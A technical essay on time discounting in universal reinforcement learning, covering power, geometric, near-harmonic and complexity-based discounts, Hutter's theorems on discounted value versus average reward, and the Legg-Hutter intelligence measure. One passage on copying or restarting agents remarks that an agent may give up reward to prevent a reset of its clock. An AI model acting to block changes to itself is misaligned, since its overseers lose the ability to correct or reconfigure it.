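The beliefs differ most in the long run, because an agent that survives for 1,000 steps probably faces a much lower risk than average. With α = 2 and β = 40, the expected risk falls from 5 per cent per step at the start to 2.5 per cent after 40 steps and 0.5 per cent after 360.

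The survival weights have a finite total only if α is greater than 1. The expected lifetime is then β/(α−1), which grows without limit as α approaches 1. Sozou's exponential prior is the case α = 1. It gives so much probability to risks near zero that the expected lifetime is infinite, so it cannot give a universal agent finite values. For the total to be finite, the agent must consider risks very close to zero less likely than the exponential prior does.

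For α = 2 and β = 1, the survival weights are 1/(1+t)², which are the quadratic weights 1/k² if step 1 is at time zero. The derivation therefore supports the quadratic discount, but the corresponding belief is extreme. The mean risk is 2 per unit of time, and the agent starts with a 75 per cent chance of ending before its second step. With β = 1,000, the weights are proportional to 1/(1,000+t)², as if the agent had already run for about 1,000 steps when it started. The prior's shape parameter α therefore sets the exponent of the power discount, and β sets the agent's apparent starting age.

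As in the hardware example, survival weights are consistent if the agent takes its own survival into account. Fedus and colleagues give the example of someone who prefers $1 million today to $1.1 million tomorrow, but prefers $1.1 million in 366 days to $1 million in 365 days. Hyperbolic weights with κ = 0.2 per day produce both preferences, because a one-day delay multiplies the weight by 0.83 if it starts today but by 0.997 if it starts in a year. A person who survives the year and updates their belief about the risk still prefers to wait the extra day. They take the $1 million only if they return to their original belief and ignore what their survival taught them about the risk.

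The averaging formula also suggests a way to compute with slow discounts. Because S(t) is a weighted mixture of geometric discounts, the discounted reward of any fixed policy is the same mixture of its geometrically discounted rewards. Fedus and colleagues train a neural network to estimate values for many discount factors at once and combine the estimates into an approximation of the hyperbolic value. They note that the method extends to other discounts. For a consistent power discount, the mixture would have to put more weight on higher values of γ as the agent ages, because the agent keeps learning that its risk is low.

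### What the designer still has to choose

Hutter claimed in 2006 that power discounting neither needs nor introduces an artificial time scale. This is largely correct, but the designer still has to make an arbitrary choice of exponent and starting age.

The exponent is a pure number, so choosing one does not contradict Hutter's claim. But the horizon is k for ε = 1 and 1,023k for ε = 0.1, and this difference persists as the agent ages. In the exploration example, an agent at step 100 accepts 14 steps of exploration if ε = 1 and about 280 if ε = 0.1. Scale invariance narrows the candidates to powers of k, and the need for a finite total rules out exponents of 1 or less, but neither condition gives a reason to choose k^(-2) over k^(-1.1).

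There is no slowest discount with a finite total. Dividing each weight γ_k by the square root of the tail sum Γ_k gives new weights that fall more slowly. Their total is still finite, because each new weight is at most twice the difference between √Γ_k and √Γ_(k+1), and these differences add up to √Γ_1. Starting from the quadratic discount and repeating this step gives horizons of about k, 3k, 15k, 255k and so on. Some discounts fall even more slowly than the near-harmonic one. For example, the weights 1/(k · ln k · (ln ln k)²), starting at k = 3, have a finite total, and their horizon at step 100 is about 1.6 billion steps.

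The starting age does bring back a time scale. Suppose the designer sets the agent's clock s steps ahead, so that the quadratic weights become 1/((k+s)(k+s+1)). The tail sum is then 1/(k+s), and the horizon is k + s. While k is much smaller than s, the horizon stays close to s, much as it would under a geometric discount. The effect fades as k grows. An offset of 1,000 steps makes the horizon about a thousand times longer at step 1, but only 0.1 per cent longer after a million steps.

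However, early decisions can have permanent consequences. One of Legg and Hutter's two agents earns 0.9 at every step, while the other explores for 80 steps at 0.2 and then earns 1. At step 1, the quadratic discount gives the exploring agent a value of 0.21, well below 0.9. If the clock starts 1,000 steps later, the exploring agent's value is 0.94. A designer who wants a new agent to explore for that long can therefore choose a suitable s, but this requires knowing roughly how long useful exploration takes, and power discounts were supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

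The right starting age is even less clear when someone restarts or copies an agent, because two copies with the same memories can act differently if their clocks differ. Suppose an agent is copied at step 1,000, and one copy keeps its clock while the other starts again at step 1. Both can take a reward of 0.3 now or a reward of 1 in ten steps. The copy with the old clock gives the later reward 98 per cent of the weight of the immediate one, so it waits. The copy with the new clock gives it only 1.5 per cent and takes the 0.3. An agent can only lose from such a reset as judged by its earlier weights, so it may be willing to give up some reward to prevent one.

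A copy can inherit its predecessor's step number along with its memories, which keeps the agent consistent. But if a program receives only some of those memories, or combines the memories of two agents of different ages, the definition of the discount doesn't determine which step number it should use. The survival interpretation offers some guidance, because it treats the step number as evidence about risk. An agent that moves to untested hardware has less reason to rely on its record of survival, and a lower step number could reflect this.

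### The choice in the literature

In 2000, Hutter was unsure whether the choice of horizon would prove marginal or central for universal agents that plan. By 2006, he was recommending the quadratic discount 1/k². He noted that power discounts have no time scale and that they mark the boundary in his theorems on when discounted value and average reward agree. A year later, Legg and Hutter still considered the quadratic discount more promising than the geometric one, but for their definition of intelligence they preferred to drop the discount and bound the total reward.

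Problem 6d in Hutter's 2009 list of open problems is to determine how much AIXI depends on its parameters: the sets of possible actions and observations, the horizon and the universal computer that defines the prior. AIXI is a unique model only if these choices make no essential difference. Hutter expects that they make none, but says that nobody has proved it. He ranks the problem last of 28 in importance and among the easier ones, though he offers these rankings only as rough guidance.

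The strict version of this expectation is false. The universal computer constructed earlier gives one chosen environment a weight of 1/2 and all others together at most 1/1024. Suppose that the first action in the chosen environment commits the agent either to earning 0.9 for ever or to exploring for 80 steps and then earning 1. Earning 0.9 leads by about 0.34 in AIXI's expected value under the quadratic discount if the clock starts at step 1. If the clock starts 1,000 steps later, exploring leads by about 0.02. The other environments can change either lead by at most about 0.001, so AIXI's first action depends on its starting age. Switching from the quadratic discount to a geometric one with γ = 0.999 also makes AIXI explore, because exploring is then worth 0.94.

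This leaves open whether the horizon matters for less contrived universal computers. Proving that it does not would require an account of which computers count as natural. Finding such an account is problem 4h on the same list. Hutter ranks it second in importance and first in difficulty, so the problem he ranks last may be harder than he suggests.

*An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, Quarel and Catt, 2024) presents universal reinforcement learning as a formal account of what it means to act intelligently in an unknown environment. In the general scheme with discounted values, the designer supplies both the discount and the universal computer. Bayes' rule shifts weight towards environments that predict well, so experience can partly correct a poor choice of universal computer. It cannot correct a poor discount, because no percept is evidence about how much the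 agent should care about the future.

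## The case for discounting by complexity, or for bounding the total reward

Every discount so far requires the designer to choose parameters, such as a last step, a factor γ, or an exponent and a starting age. Two proposals try to remove this choice. Hutter's universal discount weights each time step by its simplicity, using the same measure of complexity that the universal prior applies to environments. Legg and Hutter drop the discount and admit only environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1.

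### Weighting time steps by simplicity

In 2003, Hutter favoured the universal discount γ_k = 2^(-K(k)), where K(k) is the length of the shortest program for k. The universal computer accepts only programs that mark their own end, so no program is the beginning of another. By the Kraft inequality, the weights therefore have a finite total. Suppose the shortest programs for four steps are 0, 10, 110 and 111, so their weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Each weight is also the probability that a series of coin flips begins with that program. The flips can begin with only one of the programs, so these probabilities add up to at most 1, however many programs there are. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* uses the same inequality to define the universal distribution over numbers.

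No computable discount with a finite total can exceed the universal discount by more than a constant factor. This follows from the coding theorem, which *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) quotes from a textbook. If the weights P(k) add up to at most 1 and a program can approximate them from below, then

K(k) ≤ log₂(1/P(k)) + K(P) + c,

where c depends on neither k nor P. The universal weight 2^(-K(k)) is therefore at least 2^(-K(P)-c) times P(k).

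The proof is short if P is computable. We divide the line from 0 to 1 into consecutive pieces of lengths P(1), P(2), P(3) and so on. The piece for k contains every binary fraction that begins with a certain string of at most log₂(1/P(k)) + 2 digits. A program that includes this string and a description of P can recompute the pieces until it finds the one containing those fractions, and then print k. However, the guaranteed factor can be tiny, about a billionth if K(P) + c is 30 bits.

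For most steps, the universal discount resembles the near-harmonic one. A program can print k by stating how many binary digits it has, about log₂ k, and then listing them. Stating the number of digits takes at most about 2 log₂ log₂ k further bits, so every weight is at least a constant times 1/(k log² k). Hutter notes that for most k the weight is also no more than 1/k. Some steps can be printed by programs much shorter than their list of digits. The step 2^n needs a program only slightly longer than the one for n, so its weight is at least a constant times 1/n².

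Hutter also states, without proof, that the effective horizon grows faster than any computable function. To see why, suppose that from some step on, the horizon never exceeded f(k) for some computable function f. Start at that step and repeatedly jump ahead f(k) steps, where k is the current step. Each jump leaves at most half of the remaining weight, so at most 2^(-n) is left after n jumps. But a short program can calculate where the nth jump lands, so that step alone has a weight of at least a constant times 1/n². If the constant is a millionth, this is more than 2^(-n) from the 30th jump on, which is impossible because one step can't have more weight than the total remaining. The horizon must therefore exceed f(k) at arbitrarily late steps.

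### No computable discount is the slowest

Extending the near-harmonic discount by another logarithmic factor gives a discount that decays more slowly but still has a finite total, and this step can be repeated indefinitely.

For every other computable discount with a finite total, there is also a computable discount that gives some steps much more weight. A program can search for a step whose weight is below 1/4, then for a later step below 1/16, then for one below 1/64, and so on. The search always succeeds because the weights go to zero. The program adds 1/2 to the weight of the first step found, 1/4 to the second, 1/8 to the third, and so on. The new discount's total is only 1 larger, but its weight at the nth chosen step is more than 2^n times the old one. For the quadratic discount 1/(k(k+1)), the search finds steps 2, 4, 8 and 16, and the weight of step 16 rises from 1/272 to about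 1/15.

The universal discount therefore cannot be computable. If it were, this construction would produce a computable discount that exceeds it by an unbounded factor, which the coding theorem rules out. Hutter claims that the universal discount gives the largest horizon only among discounts that a program can approximate from below. Dividing the universal weights by the square root of their tail sum, as in the previous section, gives a discount that decays more slowly and still has a finite total, but no program can approximate that discount from below.

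### Preferring round numbers

An agent cannot calculate its own universal weights, but it can run all programs in parallel and raise the weight of step k whenever it finds a shorter program that prints k. As *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* notes, this kind of procedure approximates K only from above. The agent never knows whether it will find a still shorter program.

The weights are also very uneven. Suppose that the shortest program for 1,000,000 has 15 bits and the shortest for 837,461 has 25. Step 1,000,000 then has 1,024 times the weight of step 837,461, although it comes later. An agent at step 837,461 would give up a reward of 1 now for a reward of 0.001 at step 1,000,000. Steps such as 999,999 and 1,000,001 have most of the same advantage, since a program for a million can add or subtract 1 with a small fixed number of extra bits. The preference is odd but consistent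 over time, because each weight is tied to an absolute time step.

These jumps are unavoidable. If the weights never rose, each of the first 2^n steps would weigh at least as much as step 2^n, whose weight is at least a constant times 1/n². Their total would then be at least that constant times 2^n/n², which grows without limit. Any discount that matches every computable one up to a constant factor has the same problem, because a computable discount can put a weight of 1/n² on step 2^n.

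The long horizon can also bring back endless waiting. In the example with the reward (k−1)/k, switching at any late step gives almost the same reward, so an old agent switches at whichever remaining step has the shortest program. That step may be 2^(2^16), the enormous lifetime that Hutter suggested. The agent then has a well-defined best policy but will not survive long enough to receive the reward.

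The universal discount still depends on an arbitrary choice of universal computer. Changing the computer alters K by at most a constant, but a constant of 20 bits can change the relative weight of two steps by a factor of about a million. A designer could pick a computer on which the one-bit program 0 prints 1,000,000, which would give step 1,000,000 a weight of 1/2. AIXI already needs a universal computer for its prior, so using the same one for the discount adds no new parameter, but the choice then affects behaviour through the discount as well as the prior.

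Later theoretical work mostly uses more regular weights. Hutter's 2006 theorems assume that weights never rise, and *A Model-Free Universal AI* extends its results only to discounts that fall faster than a geometric sequence.

Hutter favours the universal discount because it can "mimic" all greedier ones. Instead of multiplying the reward at step k by 2^(-K(k)), we can cap the reward at this value. The coding theorem ensures that, for some constant c, rewards of up to c · 0.95^k stay below the cap at every step. An environment that gives rewards in this range makes the agent behave as if it had a geometric discount with γ = 0.95, so the environment determines how much early rewards count relative to late ones.

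### Leaving the timing to the environment

Legg and Hutter extend this idea in their definition of machine intelligence. They observe that a discount keeps the sum of rewards finite and sets the relative importance of early and late rewards. If the total reward in an environment can never exceed 1, the sum is finite without a discount. The environment also determines how much early and late rewards matter, since it can give large rewards early and small ones late, or the reverse.

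They define the intelligence of an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(-K(μ)) · V_μ(π),

where the sum runs over all computable environments μ that respect the limit, and V_μ(π) is the expected total reward, without weights or division. An agent scores well if it earns a lot in many environments, especially simple ones. AIXI has the highest score, because it maximises this same sum.

One of their example environments is a playground slide. At step k, resting at the bottom earns 2^(-k-4). Climbing earns nothing, but the agent then slides down at step k+1 and earns 2^(-k-1). An agent that always rests earns 1/16 in total, while one that climbs at every odd step earns 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + ... = 1/3. The rewards halve at every step, so this environment has a geometric discount with γ = 1/2 built in.

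Other environments can have a different time preference. Suppose that an "early" environment pays 2^(-k) for a correct action at step k. A "late" environment pays nothing for 100 steps and then 0.01 for each correct action at steps 101 to 200. A quick but unreliable agent is right for the first ten steps and wrong afterwards, while a slow learner is wrong for ten steps and then always right. The last two columns add up their rewards, with the early environment given a weight of 1:

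| | Early environment | Late environment | Score if both are equally complex | Score if the late one needs one more bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick agent | 0.999 | 0 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Slow learner | 0.001 | 1 | 1.001 | 0.501 |

The two agents score almost equally if the environments have the same complexity. If the late environment is one bit more complex, its weight halves and the quick agent scores much higher. The value of patience therefore depends on the lengths of the two environments' programs, even though the designer has chosen no discount.

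Taken over all environments, these program lengths amount to the universal discount. An environment that gives a reward of 1 only at step n needs a program only slightly longer than the shortest one for n. Step n therefore contributes at least a constant times 2^(-K(n)) to every agent's score. For a computable policy, it also contributes at most a constant times 2^(-K(n)). This follows from the coding theorem, which applies because the contributions of all steps add up to at most 1 and a program can approximate an upper bound for them from below by cutting off each environment's rewards at a total of 1. Legg and Hutter's measure thus gives late rewards roughly the weights that Hutter proposed in 2003, including the jumps.

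The choice of universal computer still matters. An environment might give a reward of 1 if the agent takes a certain first action and no reward otherwise. On the universal computer constructed earlier, this environment can have a weight of 1/2, and all others together at most 1/1024. An agent that takes that first action then scores at least 1/2, while one that never takes it scores at most 1/1024, whatever else either can do.

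### Environments that keep paying

A limit on total reward excludes any environment that pays a constant reward forever, even one of only 0.001 per step. It also excludes many ordinary repeated tasks. In the game Legg and Hutter use to introduce their framework, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and wins a dollar for each correct guess. Always guessing one head wins half the time, so the expected total passes their later limit of 1 after two rounds and keeps growing, and the game fits their definition only if the prizes shrink.

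They discuss the objection that the real universe need not satisfy such a limit. They answer that the universe contains no rewards, only states that something must interpret as good or bad. In humans this happens internally, as when touching something hot causes pain. A more accurate model would have a separate goal system between the agent and the environment, and the limit would apply to that system. For simplicity, they make the goal system part of the environment.

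This is a good answer to the objection that the limit is a false claim about physics. It does less to eliminate the discount, because someone still has to decide how the goal system keeps its total reward below 1. Legg and Hutter suggest geometric or harmonic discounting as a simple way to do this.

Some later versions keep the bound on total reward. *A Measure of Explanatory Effectiveness* (2023) calls the permitted environments "bounded-test environments". *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) allows negative rewards and requires every agent's expected total reward to exist and lie between −1 and 1. This rules out an environment whose rewards alternate between −1 and 1, because the running total never converges.

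Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, return to an explicit discount with a finite total and only require each reward to lie between 0 and 1. Their class of environments includes "heaven", which gives a reward of 1 at every step, and "hell", which always gives 0. Since both have positive weight, no agent can score exactly 0 or exactly 1. The explicit discount solves the problem of constant rewards, but the designer has to choose it again.

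### Testing agents on random programs

The limit on total reward causes a different problem for anyone who wants to measure intelligence in practice. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, point out that there is no general way to know whether a program will stay within the limit. For example, an environment could run another program in the background, give no reward while that program runs, and give a reward of 1 at every step after it stops. The total stays within the limit if and only if the background program never stops, which no general method can determine.

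A tester could enforce the limit by cutting off all rewards once the total reaches 1, but in the coin game this would end the test after a single correct guess. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) mentions another option, keeping the nth reward between −2^(-n) and 2^(-n). A tester can check this bound one reward at a time, but it makes late rewards negligible. The largest possible reward at step 100 is 2^(-100), just as under a geometric discount with γ = 1/2.

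Legg and Veness considered geometric discounting with bounded rewards, which would let them stop a trial once the remaining rewards could no longer change the total much. They rejected it as inefficient for studying learning over long periods, because it would give the least weight to the later steps, when an agent has probably learned the most. They instead chose trials of a fixed length with undiscounted rewards between −100 and 100.

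Their test environments are random programs in BF, a minimal programming language with eight symbols, to which they added an instruction for random numbers. Short programs come up more often, so they take a plain average over the sample instead of weighting each environment by 2^(-K(μ)). They discard any program that needs more than 1,000 computation steps in one cycle of interaction. They run each program both with its normal rewards and with the signs reversed, so an agent that acts at random has an expected score of zero.

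They compared this random agent with an agent that tracks the average reward of each action, three versions of Q-learning, and MC-AIXI, a computable approximation of AIXI. Q-learning estimates the value of each action after each observation. Most tests used 10,000 sampled programs. In trials of 100,000 steps, MC-AIXI scored highest, followed by the Q-learning agents and then the agent that only tracks averages.

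In shorter trials, all the learning agents scored lower. The simpler agents kept their order, but MC-AIXI lost its place, and attempts to modify it to score as well on short runs failed. Legg and Veness suggest that its complex model of the world takes a long time to learn but is the most powerful in the end. When they added a discount to longer trials, the results resembled those from shorter trials without one. MC-AIXI's rank therefore depended on a time scale that the testers had to choose, and the limit on total reward was supposed to make such a choice unnecessary.

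## Whether discounted value agrees with long-run average reward

*Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic* (2025) points out that most leading reinforcement learning algorithms maximise discounted reward, but researchers usually evaluate them by total or average reward. The discount is only a convenience if the training and evaluation measures agree in the long run; otherwise, choosing a discount also means choosing what counts as doing well.

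In many ordinary tasks, once γ is close enough to 1, every policy with the highest discounted value also has the highest average reward. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) cites this result from Grand-Clément and Petrik and evaluates discounted algorithms by their average reward. With a lower γ, the best policies can differ. *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (2019) objects that common algorithms such as Q-learning do not maximise average reward, and that they find different policies for different discount factors.

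No γ below 1 makes discounted value agree with long-run average reward in every computable environment. In the earlier example, the agent chooses between earning 0.9 per step forever and earning 0.2 per step while it explores, then 1 per step forever. Exploring gives the higher long-run average however many steps it takes, but an agent with γ = 0.999 explores only if it takes at most 133 steps.

Hutter's 2006 results concern whether the discounted value of a given sequence of rewards approaches the average reward as the agent ages. This is a simpler question because it involves no choice between policies.

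### Two ways to take the limit

Let U_m be the average of the first m rewards, and V_k the discounted value from step k on. Hutter keeps the discount fixed and compares the limit of U_m as m grows with the limit of V_k as k grows. He assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the discount weights have a finite sum and are monotone, meaning they never increase. He treats the rewards as a fixed sequence, but the theorems also apply to a sequence of expected rewards.

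In *A uniform Tauberian theorem in optimal control*, Oliu Barton and Vigeral (2010) recount a theorem that Hardy and Littlewood proved in 1914. This theorem takes a different limit, in which the starting step stays fixed and γ approaches 1. For any bounded sequence of rewards, the geometric value from step 1 converges if and only if the average reward does, and to the same limit.

The average of the alternating rewards 1, 0, 1, 0, ... tends to 1/2. The geometric value from step 1 is 1/(1+γ), which is 0.513 for γ = 0.95 and 0.50025 for γ = 0.999, so it also tends to 1/2 as γ approaches 1. But if γ stays at 0.95, the value is 0.513 at every odd step and 0.487 at every even step, so it never converges.

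### Rewards that come in runs

The gap can be much larger if the rewards come in runs of increasing length. Take one 1, two 0s, three 1s, four 0s and so on. The average tends to 1/2, and so does the value under the quadratic discount 1/(k(k+1)). The geometric value ends up swinging between 0 and 1:

| Step | Run that starts there | Average so far | Quadratic value | Geometric value, γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
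| 172 | 19 ones | 0.474 | 0.527 | 0.72 |
| 191 | 20 zeros | 0.526 | 0.474 | 0.27 |
| 4,852 | 99 ones | 0.495 | 0.505 | 0.994 |
| 4,951 | 100 zeros | 0.505 | 0.495 | 0.006 |

The effective horizon of the geometric discount is always 14 steps, so once the runs are long, it covers only the agent's current run. The effective horizon of the quadratic discount covers about 8 runs at step 172 and about 41 at step 4,852, and the 1s and 0s within it become more evenly balanced.

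If the runs double in length instead, as in 1, 00, 1111, 00000000, the average swings between 1/3 and 2/3, as we saw earlier. The quadratic value also swings between these limits. Each run starts at a power of two, and the tail sum at step k is 1/k, so every run holds half of the weight that remains when it starts. The value is therefore 1 − 1/2 + 1/4 − 1/8 + ... = 2/3 at the start of a run of 1s, and 1/3 at the start of a run of 0s.

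Under the near-harmonic discount 1/(k ln² k), the value on this sequence converges to 1/2, although the average reward has no limit. The horizon at step k extends to about step k², so it covers 20 runs at step 2^20, where the value is 0.512, and 100 runs at step 2^100, where the value is 0.5025.

Under a very slow power discount, the value comes close to 1/2 but does not converge. For weights k^(-1-ε), the value at the start of a late run of 1s is about 1/(1 + 2^(-ε)). With ε = 0.1, the value keeps swinging between about 0.48 and 0.52.

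### When a convergent average settles the value

Hutter's conditions use what he calls the quasi-horizon, Γ_k/γ_k. This is the number of steps for which the remaining weight would last if every step used as much as the present one. For a geometric discount it is 1/(1−γ), or 20 steps for γ = 0.95. Dividing the agent's age by the quasi-horizon gives the ratio kγ_k/Γ_k, which decides the matter:

| Discount | kγ_k/Γ_k for large k | If the average converges, must the value? | If the value converges, must the average? |
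|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric | (1−γ)k, grows without limit | no | yes |
| Quadratic | tends to 1 | yes | yes |
| Power | tends to ε | yes | yes |
| Near-harmonic | about 1/ln k, tends to 0 | yes | no |

The quasi-horizon and the effective horizon can differ widely. Under the near-harmonic discount, the quasi-horizon is about k ln k and the effective horizon is about k². Hutter leaves the formal relation between them open, so statements of his theorems in terms of "the horizon" are slightly imprecise.

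His Theorem 15 assumes that the discount is monotone and that kγ_k/Γ_k is bounded, so the quasi-horizon grows at least in proportion to age. Under these conditions, if the average reward U_m tends to α, the discounted value V_k does too.

The proof cuts the discount into flat layers. Let δ_j = γ_j − γ_(j+1), which cannot be negative because the weights never rise. Layer j gives the weight δ_j to every step from k to j. Stacking the layers for j = k, k+1, k+2 and so on gives back the original weights, so

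V_k = (1/Γ_k) · Σ_(j≥k) δ_j · [j·U_j − (k−1)·U_(k−1)].

The bracket is the total reward from step k to step j, written as the difference between two running totals. This subtraction can magnify small errors, but long layers avoid the problem. For example, if the first 1,000 rewards average 0.5 and the next ten are all 1, the overall average rises only to 0.505, while an agent that looks ten steps ahead sees only 1s.

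The formula also gives an error bound. If every average from U_(k−1) on lies within η of α, then V_k differs from α by at most

(1 + 2(k−1)γ_k/Γ_k) · η.

The factor in front of η stays below 3 for the quadratic discount, but for a geometric discount with γ = 0.95 it is about 101 at step 1,000 and keeps growing, so the bound eventually guarantees nothing.

Proposition 16 shows that Hutter's condition cannot be weakened. For every monotone discount for which kγ_k/Γ_k is unbounded, there is a reward sequence whose average converges but whose discounted value does not. Hutter constructs it from runs of 1s, each about one effective horizon long, placed at steps where the horizon is tiny compared with the agent's age. The runs take up a vanishing share of the agent's life, so the average tends to 0, but each run holds about half of the remaining weight when it starts.

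With γ = 0.95, we can set the reward to 1 for 14 consecutive steps starting at each of steps 100, 200, 400, 800 and so on, and to 0 everywhere else. After ten of these runs of 1s, the average reward is below 0.003. The discounted value is at least 0.51 at the start of every run and falls almost to 0 between runs.

A growing horizon is not enough if it grows too slowly. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) uses the weights e^(-√k)/√k, whose horizon grows like √k. The runs of length 1, 2, 3, 4 grow at the same rate, so the number of runs within the horizon doesn't grow, and the value swings between about 0.33 and 0.67. With the alternating rewards 1, 0, 1, 0, the same discount gives a limit of 1/2. Hutter's Proposition 14 explains this. The value converges if both the average reward over a stretch starting at step k converges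 as k grows and the weights are nearly equal across that stretch.

### When a convergent value settles the average

Theorem 17 covers the opposite direction. Suppose the discount is monotone and Γ_k/(kγ_k) never exceeds a constant c, so that the quasi-horizon grows at most in proportion to age. If V_k tends to α, then U_m also tends to α.

The proof gives every step in a stretch equal weight by adding scaled copies of the discount that start at different steps. For example, if the discount halves at each step, three copies can put a weight of exactly 1 on each of three steps. The first copy starts at the first step and gives weights of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. The second step is short by 1/2, so we add a copy that starts there with weight 1/2. The third step then has 1/4 + 1/4 and is also short by 1/2, so we add another copy that starts there with weight 1/2. All three steps now have weight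 1, and the later steps have a total weight of 1. If we extend the stretch to 1,000 steps, the total weight on later steps is still 1, which is only a thousandth of the weight on the stretch.

Each copy contributes a multiple of one discounted value V_j, and the spillover is a multiple of V_(m+1), where m is the last step of the stretch. If all these values are within η of α, the average reward over the stretch must be close to α too. For a stretch from step k to step m, the ratio of spillover to intended weight is

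c_m = Γ_(m+1) / (γ_m · (m−k+1)),

and the average differs from α by at most (1 + 2c_m)·η. If m is at least 2k, this is no more than (1 + 4c)·η. Hutter then divides the agent's life into its latest half, the quarter before that, the eighth before that and so on. The average over each late piece is close to α, and the early pieces make up a negligible part of the whole.

The near-harmonic discount has too much spillover. For the stretch from step 500,000 to step 1,000,000, the spillover is nearly 28 times the intended weight, so the error in the average could be large even when the error in V_(m+1) is tiny.

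Proposition 18 shows that for every monotone discount for which Γ_k/(kγ_k) is unbounded, some reward sequence has a convergent discounted value but no limiting average. Under the near-harmonic discount, one such sequence consists of 0s interrupted by runs of 1s. The runs start at about step e^(n²), for n = 2, 3, 4 and so on, and each lasts until the step number has doubled. The first three cover roughly steps 55 to 109, 8,103 to 16,205, and 8.9 million to 17.8 million. At the end of each run, the average reward is at least 1/2, because the run fills half of the steps so far. It falls close to 0 before the next run starts. The discounted value is 0.08 when the third run starts and tends to 0, because each later run holds a smaller share of the remaining discount weight.

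*A Model-Free Universal AI* covers only discounts on the geometric side of the table. For these, if the discounted value converges, so does the average reward, but the converse need not hold.

### Equality when both limits exist

Hutter's most general result, Theorem 19, needs no condition on the horizon. If the discount is monotone and the limits of discounted value and average reward both exist, the limits are equal. This covers near-harmonic discounting, where the discounted value can converge even when the average reward does not.

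If Γ_k/(kγ_k) is bounded above, Theorem 17 shows that V_k and the average reward have the same limit. Otherwise, kγ_k/Γ_k is small at arbitrarily late steps. At those steps, the error bound from Theorem 15 is small enough that V_k approaches the limit of the average. Since we have assumed that V_k converges, the whole sequence must have that limit.

The second case also covers discounts that fit neither of the earlier theorems. Hutter describes one that falls geometrically until its quasi-horizon is tiny compared with the agent's age, then near-harmonically until the quasi-horizon is huge, and repeats this cycle with ever larger extremes. An agent with this discount alternates between being extremely short-sighted and extremely patient. Either limit can exist without the other, but if both exist, they are equal.

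Monotone weights are essential. If the rewards are 1 at odd steps and 0 at even steps, and the discount gives odd steps no weight, then the discounted value is always 0 and the average is 1/2. Hutter also gives a smoother example,

γ_k = (2 + cos(π√(2k))) / k²,

in which neighbouring weights become almost equal. On the runs of length 1, 2, 3, 4, the waves of the cosine keep pace with the rewards, so that the weights are low during the 1s and high during the 0s. Both limits exist, but the average is 1/2 and the discounted value is lower. Hutter gives its limit as 1/2 − 1/π, about 0.18. That is the limit for 1 + cos. With the printed 2 + cos, it is 1/2 − 1/(2π), about 0.34. The equality fails either way.

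This matters for Hutter's universal discount 2^(-K(k)), whose weights jump up at simple numbers. Let the reward be 1 at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and 0 elsewhere. By the coding theorem, the steps from 2^n to 2^(n+1) − 1 together weigh at most a constant times 2^(-K(n)), and step 2^n alone weighs at least a smaller constant times 2^(-K(n)). The rewarded steps therefore always hold at least some fixed share of the remaining weight. The discounted value never falls below that share, even though the average reward tends to 0.

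### The same limits, but different best policies

Discounted value and long-run average reward can agree on every reward sequence and still favour different policies. In the exploration example with 80 exploring steps, the discounted value of each option at late steps equals its limiting average, by Theorem 19. But the agent has to choose at step 1, where the quadratic discount favours the steady 0.9, so it gives up 0.1 per step in the long run. The theorems describe V_k at late steps, when the agent may no longer be able to choose between the options.

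The best achievable values can also have different limits. Suppose an agent chooses a number x, works for x days without reward, rests for x days at a reward of 1 per day, and then earns nothing more. An agent with a lifetime of m days can work for half of it and rest for the other half, for an average reward of 1/2. Under a geometric discount, the value is γ^x − γ^(2x), which is at most 1/4. As m grows and γ approaches 1, the best average stays near 1/2 and the best discounted value stays near 1/4, although every policy has a long-run average of 0.

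This does not contradict Hardy and Littlewood, because the best x changes with m and with γ. In 1992, Lehrer and Sorin proved that the best average and the best discounted value have the same limit if one of them converges uniformly, that is, if a single lifetime or a single γ brings it close to its limit from every starting state. They also gave an example without uniform convergence in which the limits differ. Oliu Barton and Vigeral extend both results to continuous time. A universal agent cannot rely on uniform convergence, because its environments include tasks that need arbitrarily long preparation.

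Leike and colleagues adapt the proof of Theorem 17 to compare policies directly. They measure a policy's undiscounted regret against the best policy for the first m steps, and prove that the regret per step of the best discounted policy tends to zero under two conditions. The environment must be recoverable, so that an agent that has acted badly and then switches to the best policy eventually loses almost nothing in discounted value. The discount must have positive weights that never rise and a horizon that grows more slowly than the agent's age. If the environment is not recoverable, even the best discounted policy can lose a fixed amount per step, as in the exploration example.

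The geometric discount satisfies the condition on the horizon, but power discounts do not, because their horizon grows in proportion to age. This guarantee about policies therefore does not cover power discounts, although under them, if either of the two limits exists, so does the other.

### How much this favours power discounts

Power discounts lie on the boundary between Hutter's two conditions and satisfy both. Under any power discount, the discounted value converges if and only if the average reward does. This is an advantage for a designer who cares about average reward but needs a discount to keep values finite.

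Discounted values under all power discounts converge for the same reward sequences and to the same limits, so ε does not affect the long-run value where one exists. This weakens the objection that the exponent is arbitrary, although ε still affects how an agent behaves early on and how far the value swings when there is no limit.

Hutter's theorems apply equally to any monotone discount for which kγ_k/Γ_k stays between two positive numbers, so they do not single out the quadratic discount he prefers, or even power discounts as a group. For example, they still hold when the weights 1/k² are multiplied by a slowly changing factor such as ln k, from a step late enough for the weights to fall steadily.

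Even a designer who wants to preserve average reward may prefer the near-harmonic discount. Its value converges to the same limit as the average whenever the average has one, and it also gives a value of 1/2 to the doubling runs, where the average has no limit. However, convergence of the value no longer guarantees convergence of the average. Whether this is a defect depends on whether the designer sees the average as the true goal or as a rough measure that sometimes fails.

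Someone who does not care about the limiting average has little reason to accept the argument. If γ = 0.95 reflects a real 5% chance of ending at each step, an agent about to enter the hundred 0s that start at step 4,951 is badly off. Its value of 0.006 is more informative than an average of 1/2 that it will probably not survive long enough to receive.

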